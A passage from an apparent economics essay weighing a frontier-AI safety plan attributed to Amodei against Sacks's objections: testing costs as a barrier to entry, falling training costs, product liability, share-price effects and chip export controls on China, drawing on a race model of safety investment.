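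Sacks's objection is stronger against the testing rules. Suppose testing and evaluators cost a company $50 million a year. That would be 0.1% of OpenAI's annual sales, but half the sales of a startup that takes in $100 million. Amodei's rules are meant for frontier models, though, and a company that can spend $1 billion training one could probably afford another $50 million.

That reply would weaken over time. If training costs keep falling at their recent rate, the $1 billion model will cost about $125 million in two years, and $50 million of testing would add 40 percent to its cost. Lawmakers could raise the threshold as the frontier advanced, but cheaper models would then escape testing even if they were as dangerous as models that had required it two years earlier. It might be better for the government to pay for the tests. Tsoy finds that subsidies for safety work raise both safety investment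 and profits, at public expense.

Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability creates fewer barriers for newcomers, but it is a weak deterrent to disasters that cost more than a company is worth. Amodei wants to keep liability and add the new rules.

Slowing the leaders can also make them richer, as ceilings on deposit rates did for banks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei published the plan, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Investors may have expected a slower race to cost the companies less, or the price may have been recovering from a fall the week before. A restraint that benefits the companies can still protect the public, but that benefit is a good reason for someone else to set the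 pace.

The parts of the plan that most resemble an entry limit are aimed at China. To keep Chinese developers from catching up while American ones slow down, Amodei wants to strictly control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, block Chinese use of foreign data centres, and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, doubling a lead from 0.2 to 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5 would let the leader raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8. But if the controls also doubled the enmity between the two sides, safety would stay at 0.4.
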